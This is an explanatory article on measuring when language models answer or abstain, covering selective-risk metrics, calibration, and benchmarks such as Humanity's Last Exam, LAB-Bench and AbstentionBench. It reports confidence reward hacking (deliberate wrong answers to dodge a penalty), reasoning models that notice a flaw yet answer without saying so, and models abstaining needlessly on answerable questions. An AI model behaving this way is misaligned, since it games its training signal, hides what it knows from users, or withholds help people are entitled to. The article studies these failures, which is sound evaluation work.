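Plotting the risk at all ten cut-offs gives the risk-coverage curve, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). If the confidences carried no information, the curve would on average be flat at 40%. Useful confidences lower its left side, but the curve can still fall in places as the model answers more questions. Here the risk falls from 25% at four answers to 17% at six, because the fourth answer is wrong and the next two are right.

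A user who can tolerate a risk of 20% would look for the highest coverage within that limit, which is six answers. A user who needs a fixed share of the questions answered would compare models by their risk at that coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to convert one problem into the other. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets the acceptable risk first. An algorithm finds a confidence threshold that matches the error rate a chemist will accept, and the study then compares methods by how many predictions meet that threshold.

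### Reducing the curve to one number

To rank many systems, researchers usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the average of the selective risks at all the cut-offs. Lower is better, and the AURC for the ten answers is 0.189. With the same four errors, ranking the six right answers first would give the best possible AURC, 0.113, and ranking them last would give the worst, 0.738.

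A model can lower the area either by making fewer errors or by ranking its errors lower in confidence. Geifman and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the ranking by subtracting the best possible area, which leaves 0.076 here. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) report in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that later work found the remainder still varies with accuracy.

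Traub and colleagues also object that the area gives too much weight to confident errors. An error in the most confident answer counts at every cut-off, including those where few other answers dilute it. In a list of ten answers, it adds 0.293 to the area, 29 times as much as an error in the least confident answer.

This can reverse a comparison between two lists. If one of the four errors comes first and the other three come last, 18 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order. If the errors are in places five to eight, only 16 pairs are. Yet the first list has the higher, and therefore worse, AURC, at 0.358 compared with 0.231.

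Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the total number of questions, answered or not. An error in first place then counts ten times as much as one in last place, and the better-sorted list gets the better score, 0.16 against 0.18 (lower is better). When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six data sets, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of the data sets.

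Whether the extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the user. A laboratory that will follow up only a model's most confident suggestions has good reason to worry about errors among them, and may prefer the old measure. The full curve is useful both to this laboratory and to one that needs every question answered.

### Calibrated, well ranked, or able to decide

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so halving every confidence would leave the curve unchanged. Calibration depends on their actual values. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, as two more imaginary models show. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

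| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its right answers | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence in its wrong answers | 60% | 95% |
| Calibration error | 0% | 60% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Selective risk of its 60 surest answers | 40% | 0% |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. It is equally confident in all of them, so picking its 60 surest answers means picking 60 at random, and no cut-off would help. D is very overconfident, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Someone with a sample of D's marked answers could find that a cut-off of 97% removes all the errors, and could keep using it as long as new questions resembled the old ones.

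To calculate the calibration error, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root-mean-square version is

calibration error = √( Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub>/*N*) × (accuracy<sub>g</sub> − confidence<sub>g</sub>)² )

where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of answers in group *g* and *N* is the total. The Brier score needs no groups:

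Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures. The Brier score is sensitive to ranking as well as calibration, but it still gives a better score to C, whose confidences don't help separate right answers from wrong ones, than to D, whose confidences separate them perfectly.

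Deciding when to abstain is a further ability. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, which puts the threshold for answering at 75% confidence. If both models act on their stated confidence, C abstains on everything and scores 0. D answers everything and scores −60, although its confidences contained enough information for a perfect 60. A model could be well calibrated and rank its answers well but still answer questions on which it estimates a 10% chance of being right, because it may not act on its own estimates.

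### The penalties inside the Brier score

The Brier score seems to avoid the argument over how large the error penalty should be. In fact it contains a whole range of penalties. Imagine scoring a model at every correctness threshold *t* from 0 to 1, with the model answering whenever its confidence *c* is above *t*. At each threshold where it answers, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Then average the results, giving each threshold a weight of 2(1 − *t*). A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² on average and a wrong one loses *c*², so the average over the whole test is

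accuracy − Brier score

This comes to 0.36 for C and 0.24 for D. Combining accuracy and the Brier score in this way therefore means using a lenient mixture of penalties, in which the 50% threshold counts five times as much as the 90% threshold. Other weights give other scores. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that no mixture of this kind gives a model a reason to misstate its confidence or to answer worse than it can.

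Developers need the accuracy term if they use the score in training. Under the Brier score alone, a model that is 60% likely to be right and states 60% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.24. It could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can arise on practical data sets.

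Adding a point for each right answer, as Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed, removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. A model that reports its true probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*², which is never less than the zero it would get for a deliberate error. But if the Brier penalty counts double, a deliberate error again scores higher on any question where the model is less than 50% likely to be right.

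### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures assume that a confidence value is available, but there are several ways to get one from a language model, and they can give different values. The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model, which then writes "Confidence: 85%" after its answer. This adds only a few words and works with any chatbot. However, the model generates the number as text, and training may not have tied it to the model's success rate. Tan and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 to 2026 that found models overconfident, both before and after reinforcement learning.

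A second source is the probability that the model assigns to its answer being true. The evaluator shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability that the next word is "true". This avoids a problem with open-ended questions, where the probability of a correct answer is split among many possible wordings. The method requires one more short query and access to the model's internal probabilities, which a company may not provide. Later training may also make this probability less reliable, as happened with GPT-4's probabilities.

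An evaluator can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of ten would give a confidence of 70%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and longer answers need an extra step to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. It also misses any error that the model makes consistently. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check, for example, failed to remove about a third of GPT-5's errors.

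Filtering answers by agreement can also discard right ones. *Second Guess* (2026) tested a method based on abstention and the stability of answers in small, openly available models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the method cut a Llama model's wrong answers from 41% to 23% of questions and raised its selective accuracy from 59% to 69%. A Mistral model's wrong answers fell almost as much, from 51% to 34%, but its selective accuracy rose only from 49% to 50%. Its right answers must have fallen from 49% of questions to about 34%, so the method did little better than discarding answers at random.

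Confidence can also be based on the evidence instead of the model's assessment of itself. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) have a language model break a scientific claim into the conditions it depends on. A separate model then estimates how strongly the available sentences support or contradict each condition. The confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition.

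This requires relevant evidence and a second model, and using the largest gap as the confidence can be misleading. If a claim has two critical conditions, and the evidence firmly supports one (a gap of 0.95) but does not mention the other, the verdict will be "not enough information", but its confidence of 0.95 will come entirely from the supported condition.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

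Humanity's Last Exam asks for stated confidence. As *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the article in *Nature* about the test, explains, a model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% for each of 2,500 questions. Another language model marks the answer and copies out the confidence. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
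|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

With a calibration error of 89%, GPT-4o was almost certainly overconfident on these questions. Comparing the models is harder, because calibration error falls as accuracy rises even if confidence stays the same. A model that gave 92% confidence for every answer would have an error of about 89% with GPT-4o's accuracy and about 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini's lower error could therefore come entirely from answering more questions correctly.

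GPT-5, the newest model in the article, is only slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error is 22 points lower. This root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so GPT-5's average confidence was at most about 75%, which is still three times its accuracy.

The selection of questions also makes some of the calibration errors look worse. The organisers accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, all got it wrong. They accepted a multiple-choice question even if one model got it right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, its calibration error would be 90%. This selection most directly affects the models used as filters. It should matter less for GPT-5, which came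 later, though newer models may share some of the same mistakes.

Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, because a confident correct answer is scored as a confident error. The organisers estimate that experts disagree with about 15% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

The test also handles abstention badly. The marking instructions require the grader to record a confidence of 100 if the response contains none, and to mark a response without a final answer as incorrect. If the grader follows them literally, a plain "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence, the worst possible result for calibration.

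### Coverage and precision on LAB-Bench

Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, LAB-Bench makes use of abstention and does not record confidence. Published in 2024, it asks multiple-choice questions about practical biology research and includes the option "Insufficient information to answer this question". It reports accuracy, coverage and precision, its name for selective accuracy. On any one set of questions, accuracy equals coverage times precision.

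*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a literature-search tool for AI systems, gives scores for four of the eight categories: looking things up in databases, planning molecular cloning, manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The table shows the averages, and its last column is calculated as coverage minus accuracy.

| | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions |
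|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.0% | 83.0% | 73.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 59.6% | 35.1% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 49.0% | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with the search tool | 92.7% | 58.3% | 54.6% | 38.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered the same share of all questions correctly. But GPT-4o answered 35% of them wrongly and Claude only 22%, because Claude chose the opt-out more often and was right more often when it answered.

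GPT-5.4, a much newer model, is 15 points more accurate than either, but slightly less precise than Claude. It gained accuracy by answering far more questions at about the same risk. This is progress, because attempting more questions usually means attempting harder ones. The improvement is very small, though, for a user who counts a wrong answer as heavily as a right one. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5.4 scores 15.1 and Claude 13.5, both far below the human experts' 58.4. LAB-Bench records only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve, so its results don't show how precise GPT-5.4 would be if it abstained as often as Claude.

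The search tool had a different effect on GPT-4o, raising its precision from 49% to 54% but lowering its coverage from 70% to 65%. Accuracy alone would not show these changes, because it stayed almost the same at 35%. Small changes like these deserve some caution because the runs with the tool used only the public 80% or so of the questions, while the others used the full set.

The same study turned 91 questions from another LAB-Bench category, LitQA2, into open-ended ones. LitQA2 asks about details found only in the full text of particular papers. GPT-5.4 could abstain if the evidence it found was insufficient. With a web search it answered 92% of the questions and was right on 76% of those, and with the specialised tool it answered 96% and was right on 83%. Without any search it answered all of them and was right on only 18%, so it answered most often when it was least accurate. However,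 the option to abstain was tied to the evidence the model found, so the run without a search may not have prompted it to abstain in the same way.

The same opt-out answer can be an abstention on one question and a correct rejection on another. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), which used LitQA2 to test a literature-search system, counted "insufficient information" as "unsure" on most questions, but as correct on the few where it was the ideal answer.

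LAB-Bench's three-way scoring is not widely used, even by those who use its questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a coding model, charts only accuracy. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's successor, also charts only accuracy. It replaces multiple choice with more realistic tasks, over 1,900 in all, such as finding a figure in an unnamed paper or designing a complete cloning procedure. Models' accuracy on comparable tasks was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original.

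Laurent and colleagues had good reasons for the change, since some models were close to perfect on parts of the old test and scientists rarely get a list of options to choose from. But the new results do not report coverage and precision separately. A drop of 46 points could mean that a model now declines to answer nearly half the tasks it used to solve, or that it now gets them wrong, and the two cases would call for very different precautions in a laboratory.

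## Questions that have no valid answer

Almost every LAB-Bench question has a right answer, so a model that abstains gives up a chance to answer correctly. Other tests include questions that nobody could answer as written. The only correct response to these is to abstain or object to the question, so even a plausible direct answer is wrong.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. Missing information is one of five common reasons why a question has no valid answer:

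| Reason | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How fast is the top of the ladder sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground? | The ladder's length and the speed of its base are not given |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it |
| Unknown fact | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has decided |
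| Outdated fact | What is the audience score for the latest season of a running TV series? | It may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative inventor today? | It depends on what one values |

Kirichenko and colleagues also separate out questions whose intention is unclear, such as one from a sports fan who asks when "we" last missed a tournament. Most tests of this kind count the rejection of a false premise as an abstention, and the scores below do the same. (Answer-removed questions, which *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses to test knowledge of Arctic science, are a different case, because the question still has an answer and only the options are wrong.)

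### How the questions are built

A common method is to alter an answerable question so that it no longer has an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU that begin with background information, and made a copy of each without it. The ladder question is one example. Another, from GPQA, reads only "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", with four pairs of places in and around a cell as the answer choices.

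This method takes little work and gives every question a clear label, but few people would send a chatbot the GPQA fragment. *EARS* (2026), a study of abstention in systems of many AI agents, raises the general objection that artificially altered questions may not resemble what users ask. Deletion can also leave clues. A model with no knowledge of cell biology can detect that a question about an unnamed "they" is broken from its grammar.

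Some questions labelled unanswerable later become answerable. To collect outdated facts, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 editions of a question list and treated a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. A model trained in 2026 could have the later answer in its training data, and a model with a search tool could look it up. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, dropped a question about when a television character died, which an older test had labelled unanswerable because the character was still alive at the time.

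### Precision, recall and false alarms

A test made up only of unanswerable questions would give full marks to a system that answers nothing. The test also needs answerable questions, which should resemble the unanswerable ones closely enough that a model can't tell them apart by length or style. Xie and colleagues collected 594 of each, matched for wording and length. For example, they paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with a question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

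With both kinds of question, evaluators can calculate four measures:

abstention precision = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all abstentions

abstention recall = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

false-alarm rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable. A model abstains on 30, and 24 of those are unanswerable. Its precision is 24/30, or 80%, and its recall is 24/40, or 60%. It abstains on 6 of the 60 answerable questions, so its false-alarm rate is 10%. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, is 69%.

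If 40% of the questions are unanswerable, a system that always abstains would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%, which is fairly high for a useless system. This baseline rises with the share of unanswerable questions. In the AbstentionBench sample that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used, 45% of the questions are unanswerable, so always abstaining would give an F1 of 62%. The problem is clear from the system's false-alarm rate, which would be 100% because it abstains on every answerable question.

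Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and the model kept the same recall (60%) and false-alarm rate (10%), it would abstain correctly on 6 questions and needlessly on 9. Its precision would drop from 80% to 40%. Unanswerable questions are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, so a model with high precision on a benchmark could still annoy users with needless abstentions.

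### AbstentionBench in mid-2025

Kirichenko and colleagues, who published AbstentionBench in June 2025, shortlisted 82 datasets from the research literature. They kept 17 and added the three they had made by deleting background information, for a total of 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. They tested 20 models and used another language model to classify each reply as an abstention or not.

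Even the best of the 20 models, Qwen 2.5 32B, failed to abstain on 29% of the unanswerable questions on average. Size made almost no difference. The versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had recalls of 66%, 64% and 68%. The kind of question mattered much more. The 8-billion-parameter version abstained on 95% of the questions about outdated facts and 79% of those about unknown facts, but on only 53% of those with false premises. Across datasets, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions stripped of the patient's details.

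The result that attracted the most attention concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Two of the reasoning models were built from ordinary models also in the test, so Kirichenko and colleagues could compare each with its original.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
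| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built from it | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. The widely quoted "24%" is the average of these two falls, in percentage points. The two reasoning models' recall was about a third lower than that of the original models. They also did worse on mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which they had gained most from training.

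Two pairs are a small basis for a claim about reasoning models in general. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, about the same as most of the ordinary models, though there was no ordinary version of it to compare it with. Part of the fall could also come from the set-up. Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer" after the chain of reasoning to make the two reasoning models stop and reply, and this wording does little to encourage a model to say that a question has no answer.

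Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose makers released a copy after each stage of training, so abstention can be measured just before and just after the stage that rewards correct answers. Abstention recall fell from 53% to 51% in the small version and from 67% to 66% in the large one. These drops are consistent with the argument that right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, but they are tiny compared with the 24-point fall.

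The models' chains of reasoning often identify the flaw in the question. Given the ladder question with four options, s1.1 wrote several times that the ladder's length was missing, tried various lengths to see which would fit an option, and then gave 6√2 metres per second as its final answer without mentioning any of this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that the internal states of reasoning models contain information about whether a problem can be solved, even when their answers don't say that it can't.

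If models notice the problem but don't report it, an instruction might help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) that told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question incorrect assumptions. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. They doubt that the prompt gives models any real ability to reason about uncertainty. But if a few sentences can produce this improvement, at least some of the earlier failures came from default behaviour rather than a lack of ability. The prompt described the same kinds of question that were in the test, so it may help less with problems that nobody anticipated.

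### Results from 2026

The leading models of 2026 were tested with other questions and graders, so their results can't be compared directly with these. Still, the newer results suggest that failing to abstain is no longer the only problem.

Reasoning still seems to make models worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of newer open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions still tended to do worse, even though their prompt warned them that information might be missing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on pictures paired with instructions for a robot, some of which referred to objects that weren't in the picture. The models rarely abstained, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 abstained less when set to reason for longer.

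Some models have become much better at rejecting false premises. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports on BullshitBench, a set of questions that sound professional but make no sense. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. Anthropic's Claude models then began to object to more than 70% of them. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 57% of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 76% and Claude Mythos Preview 80%.

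False premises are harder for models to handle in specialist subjects. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) asked 350 questions about quantum computing that contain a false premise, such as that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems (it solves a few specific problems, such as factoring large numbers). Claude Opus 4.5 handled 66% correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 65%, compared with 80% and 81% on 350 ordinary open-ended questions about the same field. Every leading model scored lower on the false-premise questions, but the two sets also differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the false premises.

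The most recent results show the opposite failure, too much abstention. *EarthRecord* (2026) has models use software tools to answer questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. It always allows the answer "insufficient evidence", which is correct for 12 of the questions. Each model tried those 12 three times, and ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts. But several also abstained on questions they could have answered. The table covers 41 questions that need a map, all of them answerable. Its last two columns are calculated from the others.

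| Model | False alarms | Right when it answers | Right, of all attempts | Wrong, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69% | 22% |

Astra is almost never wrong on these questions but abstains on more than half of them. It is a better choice than GPT-6 Sol if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That advantage is hard to credit to good judgment, though. On the wider group of questions from which these 41 come, Astra and two related models usually abstained after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image, compared with five to ten calls when they answered. Astra declined 25 of those questions every time, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly on all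 three attempts, which suggests that the evidence needed to answer those 12 was available.

A model can be good at spotting bad questions and still abstain too often on good ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests how models use documents they are given, found that Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every case in which the documents contradicted each other. It also abstained needlessly at a rate of 26%, the highest in the test, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

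### What search tools do to abstention

Xie and colleagues tested whether search helps a model recognise a bad question by giving nine models their 1,188 paired questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Search might help because it can quickly confirm, for example, that Orwell didn't write *Tom Sawyer*.

Search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right by an average of 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention recall fell by 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%.

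More than half of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose recall fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Search didn't help the models abstain, but for most of them the harm was modest. The low starting point is more worrying, because even without search the models abstained on only 28% of the questions with missing context.

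When search does harm, the reason seems to be that the web and Wikipedia mostly record what people know. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini's answer without search was that dragons are mythical. With search, its answer named two lizards called water dragons and described them eating small rodents, rather than the rat eating them. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2's answer without search was that none exist, but with search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

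Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every retrieved document contained such a sign, and less than 20% of the time when none did. The documents may not explain this difference, because the questions that have such documents may also be the most obviously unanswerable. To test this, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question that explained why the information was unavailable. Recall rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked the new documents highly.

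Simply telling models in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable worked better, raising recall from 50% to 60% across six models while lowering accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points. Within a conversation, GPT-4o-mini abstained less after a series of answerable questions than after a series of unanswerable ones.

### How graders recognise an abstention

All these scores depend on deciding which replies count as abstentions. The simplest method is to search for a list of fixed phrases such as "I don't know". This is quick and easy to reproduce, but it misses any wording that isn't on the list, such as "Orwell didn't write that book". Most of the recent studies therefore use a language model as the judge.

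The two methods can give very different results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applied both to the same replies, and for one open model the abstention rate was 20% by one method and 1% by the other. Many of the replies that the judging model counted as abstentions contained no declared abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge, a small Llama model, against their own reading of 300 replies. They used half of these to refine the judge and half to test it, and its verdicts matched theirs on 88% of the test half. Questionably, they also give the judge the test's own label for whether the model should have abstained. They tell the judge that the label may be wrong, but its verdicts on ambiguous replies may still lean towards the label, which would raise both precision and recall.

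Xie and colleagues had one person read 100 of GPT-4o-mini's replies to unanswerable questions. Their judge, also GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the person on 84 of them. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge saw an abstention where the person did not. Three judging models agreed with one another more often, 92% of the time, so agreement between models is not good evidence that they match human judgment. Errors of this size can't easily explain a fall of 20 or 28 points, but they are a reason to be careful with a fall of two or three.

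Scores with the same name can also be incomparable if they come from different judges. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ran AbstentionBench with a different judge and only 18 of the 20 datasets. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, the benchmark's public results are overall scores, with no verdict for each reply. Anyone who wants to score the replies by another definition of abstention therefore has to run the models again.

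### Assumptions and clarifying questions

The main objection to these tests is that declining is often not the most helpful response. A better reply to the dog owner would be "Multiply her weight in kilograms by 5, so a 10 kg dog would need 50 mg. How much does she weigh?" This answers as much of the question as possible without knowing the dog's weight. A test that accepted only "I don't know" would mark it as a failure and encourage developers to prefer worse replies.

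AbstentionBench's judge counts a reply as an abstention if it asks for clarification, answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question, or corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question. It also counts an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. This definition is very broad. For example, when Qwen 2.5 was asked for the most innovative inventor, it replied that this was subjective and then named several people, which Kirichenko and colleagues present as a good abstention.

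Graders differ most over assumptions. "Assuming that she weighs 10 kg, give her 50 mg" answers the question, but it also shows the owner that the weight needs checking. The judge's instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list "making assumptions" among the signs of abstention. AbstentionBench's instructions are very similar but don't include this sign, so its judge has to decide whether the caveat is enough to count as abstention. Xie and colleagues' judge is stricter about search, and does not count a reply as abstention if the model expresses doubt but keeps searching or answering. This rule may account for some of the recall that their models lost with search.

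Giving partial responses their own grade is more informative. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, BullshitBench uses three judging models to mark each reply green for a clear objection, amber for a partial one and red for accepting the nonsense. The judges agree about 80% of the time. *Abstain-R1* (2026) separately scores whether a model declines and whether it correctly explains what is missing, because a model can decline for the wrong reason. Scoring explanations this way is difficult with older tests, since they don't record what a good explanation would contain.

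Lenient grading could also let a model do well on both answerable and unanswerable questions without telling them apart, by adding "but I'm not certain" to every answer. Xie and colleagues' instructions accept a correct answer to an answerable question even if the model adds that it isn't sure, and a clear expression of uncertainty can be enough to count as abstaining on an unanswerable one. AbstentionBench partly guards against this blanket hedging by running its abstention judge on the answerable questions too, where needless doubt lowers precision.

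But the objection about helpfulness doesn't excuse the worst failures. s1.1 could have stated that it was assuming a length for the ladder, so the user could correct it. Instead, it gave only the number and the letter of an option, which a reasonable grader wouldn't count as a helpful partial answer.

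## Rejecting wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Picking an option regardless, as s1.1 did with the ladder question, can earn points on an ordinary multiple-choice test. One example is a question about which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere, with nitrogen, oxygen, argon and carbon dioxide as the options. A model that chooses nitrogen scores 1 whether it recalled the answer, ruled out the other three as too scarce without recalling the answer, or only rated nitrogen a little more plausible than oxygen.

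*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) argues that a model may choose the option it rates as least incorrect, even if it does not rate that option as correct. This matters mainly when all the options are wrong, as they may be when a scientist asks a model which of four mechanisms explains a result.

Test designers can learn more by removing the correct option and checking whether the model rejects the remaining options, or by asking it to judge whether each option is correct.

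### Taking away the right option

Tests that remove the right option differ in the way out they offer, which affects what a failure means.

| Way out | Correct response | Other possible reasons for failing |
|---|---|---|
| None ("answer A or B") | Object anyway | The model is following the instruction |
| "None of the above" | Choose it | The model is in the habit of avoiding that phrase |
| "Abstain" | Choose it | The model is not unsure, so abstaining seems wrong |

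Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, offered no way out. One of their questions asks for 0 + 0, gives the options 1 and 4, and tells the model to respond only with A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum. Some prompts warned that the answer might not be listed, some gave no hint, and some told the model to pick an option even if both were wrong. These are some of the success rates on simple addition, with the models' accuracy when one option was right:

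| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to pick one | Accuracy with a right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 43% | 92% | 95% |

GPT-4o's scores of zero don't show that it couldn't add. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected without a hint and almost always did with one, so it could evidently detect the problem but followed the instruction to pick an option. Góral and colleagues also replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, although it is very unlikely that either mistook a noun for the answer to a sum. This version of the test mostly measures whether a model will break an instruction, which a user who has told it to pick an option regardless may not want.

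The same difficulty affects their comparison of training stages. Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded on 99% of the sums without a hint before it was trained to follow instructions and human preferences, and on 16% afterwards. Góral and colleagues conclude that such training can damage a model's judgment. But a model without this training would also have succeeded if it ignored the instruction and wrote out the sum. The training also does not always have this effect. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after training on preferences.

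### "None of the above"

When a test offers "none of the above", a model can reject the other options and still follow the instruction to choose a letter. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with language models in 2022. In the 2024 study of the "least incorrect" option, even showing models worked examples in which "none of the above" was right did not help much. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ever exceeded 48.5% accuracy when "none of the above" replaced the right option.

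Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, ran a larger version with 28 models on MMLU. They made two copies of each suitable question, replacing the right option with "none of the above" in one and a wrong option in the other. When "none of the above" replaced the right option, accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%, whatever the model's size. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores stayed close to the originals when it replaced a wrong option.

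The second copy shows that the phrase "none of the above" alone doesn't confuse models. However, a model that simply avoided choosing it would produce the same pattern, because it would lose nothing when the phrase was a distractor but a great deal when it was right. Tam and colleagues found a hint that such habits matter when they trained a small Llama model on questions containing the phrase, using pairs of good and bad answers. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% where the phrase was right but fell from 64% to 55% where it was a distractor, so at least part of the gain may have come from choosing the phrase more often on every question.

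The drop also varied by subject and was more than three times as large in business ethics as in college mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem calculates an answer first and then looks for it among the options, so it can detect when the answer is missing. In business ethics it has to compare the options with one another, and one will always look best.

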